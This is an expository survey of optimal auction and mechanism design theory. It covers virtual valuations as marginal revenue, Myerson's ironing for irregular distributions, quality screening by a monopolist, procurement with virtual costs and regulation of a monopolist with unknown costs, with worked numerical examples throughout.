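The optimal auction is inefficient in two ways. Sometimes the seller keeps an object that a bidder values more, and sometimes the object goes to a bidder who does not value it most. Only the first happens when the bidders' values come from the same regular distribution. Both happen in this example, and B's failure to get the object costs 2.71 on average out of a possible surplus of 20. But the optimal auction still wastes less surplus than the English auction with a minimum bid of 15, because A gets some of the objects that would go unsold in the English auction.

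A rule that depends on who is bidding as well as what they bid may be hard to adopt. Riley and Samuelson note that such a rule violates the anonymity of ordinary auctions, and Quint says that sellers never use the optimal auction for unequal bidders.

### Virtual valuation as marginal revenue

Bulow and Roberts showed that a virtual valuation is the marginal revenue of monopoly theory. Suppose a firm has 100 potential customers whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each wants one unit. At a price of 60 it sells 40 units and takes in 2,400. To sell one more, it must cut the price to 59, which brings in 59 from the new customer but loses 1 on each of the other 40, so revenue rises by 19. The virtual valuation at 60 is 20, which differs from 19 only because customers come in whole numbers.

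In general, 1 − F(v) is the quantity the firm sells at a price of v. Selling one more unit requires a price cut of 1/f(v), which costs (1 − F(v))/f(v) on the units the firm was already selling. The marginal revenue is therefore v − (1 − F(v))/f(v). A reserve price of 50 for an object worth nothing to the seller is the usual monopoly price, at which marginal revenue equals the marginal cost of zero.

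With several bidders, the auction corresponds to third-degree price discrimination, in which a monopolist charges different prices in separate markets. Each bidder corresponds to a market, and the probability that the bidder's value is above v corresponds to the share of that market's customers with values above v. Suppose markets A and B have 1,000 customers each, with values spread evenly from 0 to 10 in A and from 10 to 30 in B. If the monopolist has 950 units and no other costs, revenue is highest at prices of 7 in A and 17 in B. It sells 300 units in A and 650 in B, and marginal revenue is 4 in both. A customer in A with a value of 8 gets a unit, while a customer in B with a value of 16 does not. The prices and the handicap of 10 are the same as in the auction.

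| Optimal auction | Price-discriminating monopolist |
|---|---|
| A bidder | A market |
| Probability that the bidder's value is above v | Share of the market's customers with values above v |
| Virtual valuation | Marginal revenue |
| The seller's own value for the object | Marginal cost |
| A single object | Limited capacity |
| The object goes to the highest virtual valuation above the seller's value | Units go to the highest marginal revenues above marginal cost |
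| The winner pays the lowest value that would have won | Customers pay the lowest value served in their market |

Bulow and Roberts identify two mathematical differences between the auctioneer's problem and the monopolist's. First, a bidder's chance of winning depends on the other bidders' values, whereas a customer's chance of getting a unit depends on the monopolist's capacity, which they allow to vary at random. Second, the monopolist's total sales across all customers and markets cannot exceed capacity, while the auctioneer's probabilities of selling to each bidder must sum to at most one for every combination of values. Neither difference changes the solution, because in both problems the seller serves the highest marginal revenues first.

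Both problems assume that the seller can prevent resale. If A won the object for 7 and could resell it, B would be willing to pay more than A's value of 8. The problems differ once resale is possible, because the monopolist's customers would trade in a competitive market, while A and B would have to bargain with each other. Both problems also assume that the seller keeps the promise not to try again at a lower price.

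The marginal-revenue interpretation also helps compare auctions that are not optimal. When one bidder tends to have higher values than another, first-price and second-price auctions earn different amounts only because the weaker bidder sometimes wins the first-price auction despite having the lower value. Quint explains that the first-price auction earns more if, in those cases, the weaker bidder has the higher virtual valuation on average.

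*The Simple Economics of Approximately Optimal Auctions* (2012) extends the idea beyond bidders who care only about their average gains. According to Quint, the more general preferences it covers include those of bidders who are risk-averse or have limited budgets. For each bidder, the seller calculates the maximum revenue obtainable at each probability of serving that bidder, and uses the slope of this curve as the bidder's marginal revenue. Serving the bidders with the highest marginal revenues is still optimal if the curves satisfy a condition called revenue linearity, and approximately optimal if they nearly satisfy it. The survey *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) describes a geometric proof, also based on marginal revenue, that a price drawn at random from a regular distribution earns at least half as much from a single buyer as the best price.

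## Ironing when virtual valuations do not rise with values

When a distribution is irregular, selling to the bidder with the highest virtual valuation can break the monotonicity that honest reporting requires. Myerson fixed this by replacing the virtual valuation with an "ironed" version that never falls as the value rises.

### Regular distributions and the hazard rate

The deduction in the virtual valuation, (1 − F(v))/f(v), is the reciprocal of the hazard rate, f(v)/(1 − F(v)). The hazard rate at v is the rate at which buyers still willing to pay v drop out as a seller gradually raises the price. If the hazard rate never falls as v rises, the deduction never grows, so the virtual valuation rises at least as fast as the value, as Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) note in *Targeting Makes Sample Efficiency in Auction Design*. Regularity is a weaker condition because it lets the deduction grow,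 but more slowly than the value.

The hazard rate never falls if the logarithm of the density is concave, as it is for the uniform, normal and exponential distributions. In *Log-concave probability and its applications*, Bagnoli and Bergstrom (2005) classify many common distributions by whether they have this property. Power laws, in which a few buyers have very high values, fail the hazard-rate condition but may still be regular.

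| Distribution of values | Hazard rate | Virtual valuation | Regular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even from 0 to 1 | 1/(1 − v), rising | 2v − 1 | Yes |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 1, constant | v − 1 | Yes |
| Power law, 1 − F(v) = 1/v² for v above 1 | 2/v, falling | v/2 | Yes |
| Power law, 1 − F(v) = 1/v for v above 1 | 1/v, falling | 0 | On the boundary |
| Power law, 1 − F(v) = 1/√v for v above 1 | 1/(2v), falling | −v | No |

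On the boundary, every price above 1 earns the same average revenue of 1. *The Quantitative View of Myerson Regularity* (2016) notes that revenue can be an arbitrarily small share of the total surplus there. For example, if every value above 1,000 is lowered to 1,000, the average value is 7.9, but no price earns more than 1.

Irregular distributions often arise when the seller faces a mixture of kinds of buyer, but they can also arise when the seller learns something about a buyer. In *Randomly Wrong Signals* (2025), the seller sees a prediction of the buyer's value that may be worthless. Suppose values are exponential with mean 1, the prediction is 4, and the seller thinks it has a 10% chance of being right. The seller's beliefs now have a lump of probability at 4, which makes it costlier to sell at prices just below 4, so the virtual valuation falls as the value rises from about 2.2 to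 4.

### Why the simple rule fails

Suppose three quarters of values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and one quarter evenly from 10 to 20. The density is 0.075 below 10 and 0.025 above it, so the virtual valuation is

φ(v) = 2v − 13.33 below 10, and φ(v) = 2v − 20 above 10.

The virtual valuation drops from 6.67 to 0 at a value of 10. Serving a buyer on either side of 10 lowers what the seller can charge the quarter of buyers with values above 10, but there are only a third as many buyers just above 10 as just below it to offset that loss.

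Suppose two such bidders compete for an object that is worth nothing to the seller, who sells to the bidder with the highest virtual valuation, provided it is positive. A bidder with a value just below 10 would win five times out of six, while one with a value just above 10 would win only half the time.

This rule is not monotone, so no payments can make bidders report honestly. For example, if the rival's value is 8.5, a bidder who reports 9 wins and one who reports 11 loses. Any payment for losing large enough to stop a bidder with a value of 11 from reporting 9 would tempt a bidder with a value of 9 to report 11.

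### Myerson's procedure

Myerson irons the virtual valuation in four steps. The steps use a bidder's rank x = F(v), the share of the distribution at or below the bidder's value. All ranks are equally likely, so averaging over them is simple.

1. Write the virtual valuation as a function of rank: h(x) = φ(F⁻¹(x)). In the example, h(x) is 26.67x − 13.33 for ranks up to 0.75 and 80x − 60 for higher ranks.
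2. Add it up from the lowest rank: H(x) = ∫₀ˣ h(r) dr. This gives 13.33x² − 13.33x up to 0.75, and 40x² − 60x + 20 beyond it.
3. Find the convex hull G of H, which is the highest convex function that never exceeds H. It has the shape of a string pulled tight against the curve from below. Here H has a kink at 0.75, where its slope drops from 6.67 to 0, and G passes under the kink in a straight line.
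4. Take the slope g of G. The ironed virtual valuation of a bidder with value v is g(F(v)).

The straight line must touch H at both ends, so its slope m is the average of h over the ranks between them. On a graph of h, the area above m to the left of the drop must therefore equal the area below m to the right of it. Both areas are triangles. The first has height 6.67 − m and width (6.67 − m)/26.67, and the second has height m and width m/80. Setting the areas equal gives

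3(6.67 − m)² = m², so m = √3·(6.67 − m) = 4.23.

The virtual valuation equals 4.23 at v = 8.78 on the lower branch and at v = 12.11 on the upper branch. About 14% of bidders have values between these two points, and for them the ironed virtual valuation is constant at 4.23. Outside this range, it equals the original virtual valuation.

The same steps work for any function of the value, and *Optimal Auction Design for Constrained Buyers* (2026) states them in that general form. *Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026) uses ironing to assign tasks to agents under contracts. Some distributions need more than one flat stretch, and *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (2026) constructs one that needs infinitely many.

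### Why the ironed rule is optimal

Let q(x) be a bidder's chance of winning at rank x. The bidder's expected contribution to virtual surplus is the integral of h·q. Replacing h with g and integrating the difference by parts gives

∫₀¹ h(x)·q(x) dx = ∫₀¹ g(x)·q(x) dx − ∫₀¹ [H(x) − G(x)] dq(x).

The boundary terms are zero because H and G are equal at both ends. The last integral multiplies each increase in q, the chance of winning, by the gap between H and G at that rank. H is never below G, and incentive compatibility requires that q never falls, so this integral can only reduce the total. Virtual surplus is therefore at most ironed virtual surplus in any incentive-compatible auction.

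The ironed rule achieves this upper limit. It gives the object to the bidder with the highest ironed virtual valuation, provided that this exceeds the seller's own value, and so maximises ironed virtual surplus for every combination of reports. It also makes the correction zero. Wherever H is above G, G is a straight line and g is constant, so all bidders in that range have the same ironed virtual valuation and the same chance of winning. Because q does not increase there, the gap between H and G adds nothing to the correction.

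### The revenue curve

The revenue curve R(y) = y·F⁻¹(1 − y) gives a seller's expected revenue from one buyer at the price that sells with probability y. Its slope is marginal revenue, which equals the virtual valuation at that price. A distribution is therefore regular exactly when the curve is concave, as Hartline shows. Myerson's H is the same curve turned upside down and reversed, apart from a constant, so taking the convex hull of H is equivalent to taking the concave hull of R, the lowest concave curve that is never below it. Brown University's *Non-regular Distributions & Ironing* (2025) proves the optimality result in this form.

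A seller can reach any point on the concave hull by choosing at random between two prices. In the example, a price of 10 sells a quarter of the time and earns 2.5. The seller could instead charge 8.78 with probability 0.37 and 12.11 with probability 0.63. This also sells a quarter of the time but earns 2.61.

With one buyer and an object of no value to the seller, there is no reason to do this, because a price of 6.67 earns 3.33. Ironing still affects how the best price depends on the seller's own value for the object. The best price is 8.77 at an own value of 4.2 and 12.15 at 4.3, and no price between 8.78 and 12.11 is best at any own value.

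Random prices can raise revenue when supply is limited. Bulow and Roberts consider a monopolist with 20 units, no costs and an irregular demand curve. Selling all 20 at the market-clearing price of 60 brings in 1,200. The monopolist can instead offer a guaranteed unit for 65, or a one-in-three chance to buy a unit for 55. The 15 customers with values above 70 take the guaranteed unit, and the 15 with values between 55 and 70 enter the lottery for the other five. Revenue rises to 1,250. A customer with a value of 70 has an expected gain of 5 from either option, so 65 is the most the monopolist can charge for the guaranteed unit.

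Bulow and Roberts trace ironing to a 1931 numerical example by Harold Hotelling about a monopolist selling an exhaustible resource, and they credit Mussa and Rosen with the first full version.

The concave hull is also the revenue curve of some regular distribution. *Algorithmic Pricing via Virtual Valuations* (2008) constructs that distribution and shows that its ordinary virtual valuation equals the original distribution's ironed virtual valuation. This lets researchers extend some proofs for regular distributions to irregular ones.

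### Unequal bidders treated alike

In the optimal auction for the two-bidder example, the reserve price is 6.67 and the seller pools all values between 8.78 and 12.11. If the bidders' values are 9 and 12, the seller draws lots and the winner pays 8.78, so half the time the object goes to the bidder who values it less.

A bidder with a value above 12.11 wins outright against a rival in the pooled range and pays 10.45. With a value of exactly 12.11, the bidder could instead claim a lower value and have a half chance of buying the object at 8.78, an expected gain of 1.67, so the price for winning outright must leave the bidder at least that gain. In Hartline's general formula, a bidder who outbids k − 1 rivals in a pooled range from a to b pays b − (b − a)/k.

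Compared with a second-price auction with the same reserve price, pooling has two effects on revenue:

- About once in 48 auctions, both values are in the pooled range. The winner pays 8.78, whereas the second-price auction would bring in 9.48 on average.
- About once in 18 auctions, one value is in the range and the other is above it. The winner pays 10.45, compared with an average of 10 in the second-price auction.

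Overall, pooling raises expected revenue from 5.694 to 5.705, a gain of only 0.2%. Selling to the bidder with the highest original virtual valuation would have raised 5.741 if bidders could have been kept honest.

Bulow and Roberts point out that the seller could break ties by alphabetical order of the bidders' names instead of drawing lots. In the example, the bidder whose name comes first would pay 8.78 to beat a rival in the pooled range. To beat a rival in that range, the other bidder would need a value above 12.11 and would pay 12.11. Average revenue is the same as with drawing lots, because tied bidders have equal ironed virtual valuations.

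Pooling also makes no difference if the whole range lies below the reserve price. If the object is worth 5 to the seller, an ordinary second-price auction with a reserve price of 12.5 is optimal despite the irregular distribution.

### Finitely many types

With a finite list of possible values, the density becomes a probability and the deduction depends on the gap to the next value. Let the values be v₁ < v₂ < …, let pᵣ be the probability of vᵣ, and let Pᵣ be the probability of a value higher than vᵣ. In *On the sufficiency of unidirectional incentive compatibility in auctions*, Yoon (2026) gives the virtual valuation as

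φᵣ = vᵣ − (vᵣ₊₁ − vᵣ)·Pᵣ/pᵣ.

For the highest value, the deduction is zero. The revenue curve becomes a set of points, one for each price the seller might charge, joined by straight lines whose slopes are the virtual valuations. To iron them, the seller replaces the curve with its concave hull, as before. Suppose a bidder's value is 10, 12 or 20:

| Value | Probability | Chance of selling at this price | Revenue at this price | Virtual valuation | Ironed |
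|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 3.33 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6 | −20 | 3.33 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8 | 20 | 20 |

The point for a price of 12 lies below the line joining the other two points, so the seller pools the values 10 and 12. Their ironed virtual valuation is the average of 8 and −20, weighted by probability.

Pooling matters much more here than in the earlier example. Suppose two bidders have values of 20 and 10. If the higher value always won, the first bidder could claim 12 and win at a price of 11, so the seller could charge no more than 11. With pooling, claiming 12 would give the first bidder only a half chance of buying at 10, for an expected gain of 5, so the seller can charge 15. This pair of values occurs 40% of the time. Averaged over all pairs, pooling raises the seller's maximum expected revenue from 12.6 to 14.

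Yoon proves that the seller never pools the highest value with any other. He also shows that the seller would earn no more if bidders could understate their values but not exaggerate them. A bidder can claim any value below their own, so their rent depends on the best chance of winning offered to any bidder with a lower value. Giving a bidder with a value of 12 a worse chance than one with a value of 10 would therefore not reduce the rent of a bidder with a value of 20.

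Myerson's original procedure requires a positive density throughout the range of values, which rules out gaps in that range and individual values with positive probability. *Optimal Auctions with General Distributions* (Skreta, 2007) extends ironing to discrete, continuous and mixed distributions.

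## Virtual surplus in general, and virtual cost in procurement

In an auction for a single object, the seller chooses only each bidder's chance of winning. Other principals choose the quality of a product, the size of an order or the output of a regulated firm. Myerson's argument still applies if each agent's private information is a single number. It also applies with the roles reversed, when the principal is buying.

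### The general formula

Let x be the quantity or quality that the principal chooses for an agent of type θ, and let u(x, θ) be what x is worth to that agent before any payment. The total surplus S(x, θ) is u(x, θ) minus the principal's cost of providing x, or u(x, θ) plus the principal's benefit from x. In the auction, x was the chance of winning and u(x, θ) was θx.

The envelope formula still holds, with ∂u/∂θ, the rate at which u rises with the type, in place of the chance of winning. Averaging the rents over all types as before gives

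U(a) + E[ (1 − F(θ))/f(θ) · ∂u/∂θ ].

The principal keeps the total surplus minus this rent. If the lowest type gains nothing, the principal's expected payoff is

E[ S(x(θ), θ) − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ) · ∂u/∂θ ].

The expression in square brackets is the virtual surplus from type θ. For each type separately, the principal chooses the x that maximises it. When u = θx and x costs nothing to provide, the virtual surplus is the virtual valuation times x, as in the auction.

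### Single crossing

Choosing x separately for each type works only if no agent gains by lying about its type. To guarantee this, economists usually assume single crossing, which means that agents with higher types gain more from any increase in x (∂u/∂θ rises with x).

The term "single crossing" comes from a graph with x on the horizontal axis and the payment on the vertical axis. An indifference curve joins combinations that an agent likes equally. Under single crossing, the higher type's curve is steeper wherever two types' curves meet, so they can meet only once. Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Monopoly with incomplete information*, point out that a seller can sort buyers because they differ in how much they would pay for a little more.

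Suppose some buyers would pay 2 extra for the premium version of a product and others would pay 5 extra. A price difference of 4 separates them. If every buyer would pay exactly 4 extra, no price difference would separate them by type, even if some buyers liked the product far more than others.

Single crossing also makes the test for honesty simple. An agent of type θ who reports r gets U(r) plus the difference between what x(r) is worth to type θ and to type r. Compared with this lie, honesty gains the agent

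∫ᵣᶿ [ ∂u/∂θ(x(s), s) − ∂u/∂θ(x(r), s) ] ds.

If x never falls as the type rises, x(s) is at least x(r) for every s above r. Single crossing then ensures that the expression in brackets is never negative, so no agent gains by understating its type or, by the same reasoning, by overstating it. If keen buyers instead cared less than others about further improvements, a rule that gave them better versions would make the expression negative and give them a reason to lie.

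Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, call the requirement that this integral never be negative "integral monotonicity". It is necessary and sufficient for honest reporting, with or without single crossing, but it is usually hard to check. With single crossing and a one-dimensional x, it reduces to the rule that x must not fall as the type rises. If choosing x separately for each type breaks that rule, the principal has to iron those choices.

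In the formula, 1 − F is zero for the highest type, so nothing is deducted from the surplus and that type gets the efficient x. Every other type gets at most the efficient amount, because the deduction grows with x. Maskin and Riley prove the same pattern for a finite number of buyer types. In their model, the only lie that limits the seller is a buyer's claim to be the next type down.

### A monopolist's product line

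A simple application is Mussa and Rosen's monopolist, who sells a product in several qualities. Suppose a version of quality q costs q²/2 to make and is worth θq to a buyer with taste θ. Tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each buyer wants one unit. Total surplus, θq − q²/2, is highest at q = θ, so a buyer with taste 0.8 should get quality 0.8.

Here ∂u/∂θ is q and (1 − F)/f is 1 − θ, so the virtual surplus is

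θq − q²/2 − (1 − θ)q = (2θ − 1)q − q²/2.

This is highest at q = 2θ − 1 if θ is above 1/2, and at q = 0 otherwise. The monopolist excludes half the buyers, although each of them would pay more than the cost of some version. Every other buyer gets less than the efficient quality, except the buyer with a taste of 1.

By the envelope formula, a buyer with taste θ above 1/2 earns a rent of (θ − 1/2)². Subtracting this rent from the buyer's value, θq, gives a price of q/2 + q²/4 for quality q.

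| Buyer's taste | Efficient quality | Quality sold | Price | Cost | Buyer's gain | Buyer's gain if prices equalled costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | – | – | – | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last two columns illustrate a result that Mussa and Rosen prove in general. The buyers who value quality most lose the most under monopoly compared with competition, even though they receive the same quality. The monopolist lowers the quality of the other versions to charge these buyers more.

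The monopolist earns 1/12 per potential buyer and the buyers gain 1/24 on average. An efficient market would produce a surplus of 1/6, so 1/24 is lost. Half the loss comes from excluding buyers and half from lowering quality for the buyers who remain.

The monopolist earns more by offering a range of versions than by offering just one. The best single version has a quality of 2/3 and a price of 4/9, and only a third of buyers would take it. Profit would be 2/27, about 11% less than with the full range.

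Mussa and Rosen's monopolist also sells a wider range of qualities to a given set of buyers than competitive firms would. In the example, buyers with tastes above 1/2 get qualities from 0 to 1 instead of from 1/2 to 1. Where the monopolist has to iron, it sells a group of buyers a single quality, at which marginal cost equals the group's average marginal revenue.

The distortion disappears if buyers do not differ. Mussa and Rosen use this to explain Swan's earlier finding that a monopolist makes durable goods last as long as competitive firms would. If all consumers face the same interest rate, they place the same value on a longer-lasting product, so the monopolist has no reason to screen them. If interest rates differ between consumers, the monopolist distorts durability as it would any other quality.

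The same calculation explains quantity discounts. Suppose q is a number of units that cost nothing to produce and are worth θq − q²/2 to the buyer. The total surplus and ∂u/∂θ are the same as before, so the seller again chooses q = 2θ − 1. The total price is now q/2 − q²/4, or 0.45 per unit for a purchase of 0.2 and 0.25 per unit for a purchase of 1. Maskin and Riley show that charging less per unit for larger purchases is optimal in a broad class of cases.

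### From value to cost

Maskin and Riley point out that their model also describes an employer who pays workers by the piece without knowing their costs. The employer and worker share the value of the output minus the worker's cost, just as a seller and buyer share the gains from a sale. But here the employer least wants to hire the workers with high costs.

Consider a supplier with a private cost c between a and b. Let x(c) be its chance of being hired if it reports c. If its cost rises slightly, its gain falls at the rate x(c), so the supplier with the highest cost has the lowest rent:

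U(c) = U(b) + ∫꜀ᵇ x(s) ds.

The average rent follows as before, except that hiring at a cost of s now adds to the rents of suppliers with costs below s, so F(s) replaces 1 − F(s). It equals U(b) plus the integral of x(s)·F(s). Adding the supplier's average cost of doing the work gives the buyer's expected payment:

E[p(c)] = E[ (c + F(c)/f(c))·x(c) ] + U(b).

The virtual cost, c + F(c)/f(c), is the supplier's cost c plus the extra rent that the buyer must leave to cheaper suppliers if it is willing to hire at c. *From Welfare to Utility* (Eden, Goldner and colleagues, 2026) states the corresponding condition for honest reporting, which is that a supplier's chance of being hired must not rise with its reported cost.

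| | Selling an object | Buying work |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's type | Value v | Cost c |
| Tempting lie | Claiming a lower value | Claiming a higher cost |
| Virtual value or cost | v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) | c + F(c)/f(c) |
| Type with no distortion | Highest value | Lowest cost |
| Reserve price | Lowest price the seller accepts | Highest price the buyer pays |

A virtual cost is a buyer's marginal spending, just as a virtual valuation is a seller's marginal revenue. Suppose 100 suppliers have costs spread evenly from 0 to 100. At a price of 40, a firm hires 40 of them and spends 1,600. To hire one more, it must pay all 41 suppliers 41 each, or 1,681 in total, so the extra supplier adds 81 to spending. The virtual cost at 40 is 80, which differs from 81 only because suppliers come in whole numbers.

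### The optimal offer and the optimal procurement auction

Suppose a task is worth 1 to a firm, and the only available supplier has a cost c spread evenly from 0 to 1. The virtual cost is 2c, which is below the task's value when c is below 1/2. The firm should therefore make a single offer of 1/2. The supplier accepts half the time, so the firm's expected gain is 1/4. As in the one-buyer example, that is half of what it would gain if it could see the supplier's cost.

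The best offer depends on what the task is worth to the firm. If the task is worth 1.5, the firm should offer 0.75. If it is worth 2 or more, that is at least the highest virtual cost, so the firm should offer 1 to be sure of hiring the supplier.

When two such suppliers compete for the task worth 1, the firm should hire the cheaper one if its cost is below 1/2, and pay it the lower of the rival's cost and 1/2. The surplus from hiring a supplier, 1 − c, is spread evenly from 0 to 1, as the bidders' values were in the two-bidder auction, so the numbers are the same. The firm's expected gain is 5/12, compared with 1/3 if it always hired the cheaper supplier and paid the other's cost.

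When suppliers have different cost distributions, the optimal auction may hire the one with the higher cost. Suppose A's cost is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and B's from 5 to 15. At cost c, A's virtual cost is 2c and B's is 2c − 5. If A's cost is 6 and B's is 8, A's virtual cost is 12 and B's is 11, so B gets the job. If the task is worth at least 12 to the buyer, the buyer pays B 8.5, the cost at which B's virtual cost would equal A's.

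In effect, the firm subtracts 2.5 from B's cost before comparing it with A's. As in the auction with unequal bidders, this handicap limits what the stronger agent, here A, can gain by misreporting.

To see how much this saves, suppose the task is worth at least 20, so that the firm always hires someone. The table compares the optimal auction with two auctions in which the cheaper supplier always wins and is paid the rival's cost. One of these two caps the payment at 10, which is still enough to hire A whatever A's cost.

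| Procedure | Average payment | Average cost of the work | Suppliers' average rents | Chance that the costlier supplier wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper supplier wins, no limit on payment | 10.21 | 4.79 | 5.42 | 0 |
| Cheaper supplier wins, payment of at most 10 | 8.96 | 4.79 | 4.17 | 0 |
| Optimal auction | 8.59 | 5.00 | 3.59 | 16% |

Most of the saving comes from the payment limit. Favouring B saves another 0.36, or 4%, even though it raises the average cost of the work by 0.21. A government that cared about the total cost to society might therefore prefer the ordinary auction with a limit of 10.

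### Regulating a firm with unknown costs

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, applied this reasoning to a monopoly, such as a utility, that knows its costs better than its regulator does. The regulator sets the firm's price and a subsidy or tax, both based on the cost the firm reports. These terms must ensure that the firm does not make a loss and cannot gain by misreporting.

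In the simplest version, each unit costs c to produce, and only the firm knows c. The regulator maximises the consumers' gain, net of any subsidy they pay for, plus α times the firm's profit, where α is between 0 and 1. A weight below 1 means the regulator would rather leave a dollar with consumers than with shareholders, perhaps because the shareholders are richer or live elsewhere.

The consumers' gain is the total surplus minus the firm's profit, so the regulator's objective equals the total surplus minus (1 − α) times the profit. That profit is an information rent, and its average is the expected value of output times F(c)/f(c). Each unit of output therefore has a virtual cost of c + (1 − α)F(c)/f(c). The regulator should expand output until the last unit is worth exactly this much to consumers, which means setting

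price = c + (1 − α)·F(c)/f(c).

Only the firm with the lowest possible cost always charges its true cost. Amador and Bagwell (2022) explain in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* that if there is also a fixed cost of operating, the regulator shuts the firm down whenever consumer surplus at this price would be less than the fixed cost.

The trade-off is easy to see in the version with two possible costs in Armstrong and Sappington's *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (2005). Suppose consumers buy 10 − p units at a price of p, the firm's unit cost is equally likely to be 2 or 4, and α is 0. If the regulator always set the price equal to the reported cost, a firm with a cost of 2 could report 4 and make a profit of 2 on each of 6 units, so the regulator would have to let it earn 12 for reporting honestly.

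Raising the price to 6 for a firm that reports a cost of 4 cuts that firm's sales from 6 units to 4 and the lower-cost firm's rent from 12 to 8. Half the time, the firm has the lower cost and the regulator saves 4 in rent. The other half of the time, consumers lose two units that were worth an average of 1 more than they cost to produce, a loss of 2. The regulator gains 1 on average, and 6 is the best price.

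### The weight on profit

Suppose that consumers buy 1 − p units at price p and that the firm's cost c is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The regulated price is then (2 − α)c.

| Policy | Price | Firm produces if its cost is | Consumers' average gain | Firm's average profit | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 2c | below 1/2 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| α = 1/2 | 1.5c | below 2/3 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.019 |
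| α = 1 | c | below 1 | 0 | 0.167 | 0 |
| No regulation | (1 + c)/2 | below 1 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.042 |

When α is 0, the regulator cares only about consumers and treats the firm's whole rent as a cost. The problem is then mathematically the same as the monopolist's choice of qualities, with 1 − c in place of the buyer's taste. The regulated price can be higher than the price an unregulated monopolist would charge. For example, a firm with a cost of 0.4 charges 0.8 under regulation and would charge 0.7 without it. The regulator accepts the higher price because it makes reporting a high cost less attractive.

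In this example, regulation with α = 0 wastes as much surplus as no regulation, but consumers get two thirds of the remaining surplus instead of one third. The regulator achieves this by subsidizing firms that report costs below 1/6 and taxing firms that report costs between 1/6 and 1/2.

When α is 1, the regulator does not mind who gets the surplus, so leaving rents to the firm does not reduce welfare, and the price equals the firm's cost. Armstrong and Sappington describe a simple way to achieve this, which Loeb and Magat proposed in 1979. The regulator lets the firm choose its own price and pays it a subsidy equal to the consumer surplus at that price. The firm then receives the whole social surplus, so it chooses the efficient price. The regulator needs to know the demand curve but nothing about the firm's costs.

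The drawback is that consumers pay as much in subsidies as they gain from the product. The regulator can recover some of the subsidy if it knows that costs are never very high. If the highest possible cost in the example were 1/2, even a firm with that cost would gain 1/8 under the scheme, so the regulator could charge every firm a fee of 1/8 without driving any away.

Another reason to dislike rents, besides concern for consumers, is that subsidies require taxes, which discourage useful activity. Armstrong and Sappington cite an estimate by Laffont that raising a dollar of tax costs taxpayers about $1.30 in developed countries, and much more in poorer ones. They report that models based on this cost lead to broadly similar conclusions.

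### When private information costs less, and when subsidies are impossible

A firm does not always earn a rent from its private information. Armstrong and Sappington consider a firm whose fixed cost is higher when its unit cost is lower, perhaps because it has bought better equipment. In the example with unit costs of 2 and 4, suppose the fixed cost is 14 higher when the unit cost is 2. If a firm with a unit cost of 2 claims 4, it overstates the cost of producing 6 units by 12 but understates its fixed cost by 14. If a firm with a unit cost of 4 claims 2, it understates the cost of producing 8 units by 16 and overstates its fixed cost by 14. Neither lie is profitable, so the regulator can set efficient prices and leave no rent.

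Private information about demand can be harmless too. If the regulator knows that each unit costs 3, it can set a price of 3 and pay the fixed cost directly. The firm then breaks even whatever the demand, so it gains nothing by misreporting demand. In the general formula, ∂u/∂θ is zero.

Baron and Myerson's policy relies on subsidies, which many regulators cannot pay. Wei and Zou (2025), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, mention a French ferry operator that had to repay €220 million because the European Union ruled its subsidy illegal. They study a regulator who can tax the firm but not subsidise it. The formula for the consumer price then gains a third term, which can keep the price above cost even when α is 1. Without subsidies, the regulator can reward a firm for reporting a low cost only by letting it charge more than that cost.

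Wei and Zou give conditions under which the best policy leaves prices below a certain level untaxed and taxes higher prices at increasing rates. In other markets, the regulator does best not to intervene. If taxes are impossible as well, Amador and Bagwell show that a price cap is optimal for a range of demand curves and cost distributions. Price caps are common in practice, but they are not optimal in Baron and Myerson's original model. All these results assume that the regulator knows the distribution of costs, an assumption that Guo and Shmaya drop.

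### Buying content and buying on a budget

*GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2025) uses virtual costs to study an online platform that needs set amounts of content in several fields, such as sports and music. The platform buys some content from human creators, who alone know their costs, and produces the rest with generative AI trained on the human work. Content in one field may also help the AI produce content in another.

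To minimise its expected payments, the platform replaces each creator's reported cost with the virtual cost and chooses the cheapest combination of purchases that meets all its needs. Ai and colleagues find that it buys some human work in every field and gets more content than it needs in some of them. In one simulation, work in field 1 helped the AI in field 2, with no effect in the other direction. When the platform needed 20 units in field 2, it bought about 10 units of human work in field 1, even when it needed much less in field 1.

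The finding that no field disappears depends on the model's assumptions that each additional unit of human work costs at least as much as the one before and teaches the AI no more than the one before. Under these assumptions, the first units in any field are the best value. Real creative markets may not behave this way.

Ai and colleagues also consider a platform that buys through a broker and must fix the quantities before creators report their costs. The platform can no longer shift purchases towards creators whose costs turn out to be low, and it pays as if every creator had the highest possible cost. It earns less than it would by dealing with creators directly, and the broker makes no profit.

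Eden and colleagues study a buyer with a limited budget who wants to maximise the value of the services it buys minus what it pays for them. If the budget has to hold only on average, and each supplier's virtual cost rises with its actual cost, the buyer should offer each supplier a fixed price. Without a budget limit, that price would be the cost at which the supplier's virtual cost equals the value of its service, and a tight budget lowers the prices.

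Suppose ten suppliers have costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each one's service is worth 1 to the buyer. Without a budget, the buyer offers each supplier 1/2, spends 2.5 on average and gains 2.5. With an average budget of 1.6, the buyer offers each 0.4 and gains 2.4. Spending falls by 36% but the gain falls by only 4%, because the suppliers the buyer loses had virtual costs close to the value of their services.

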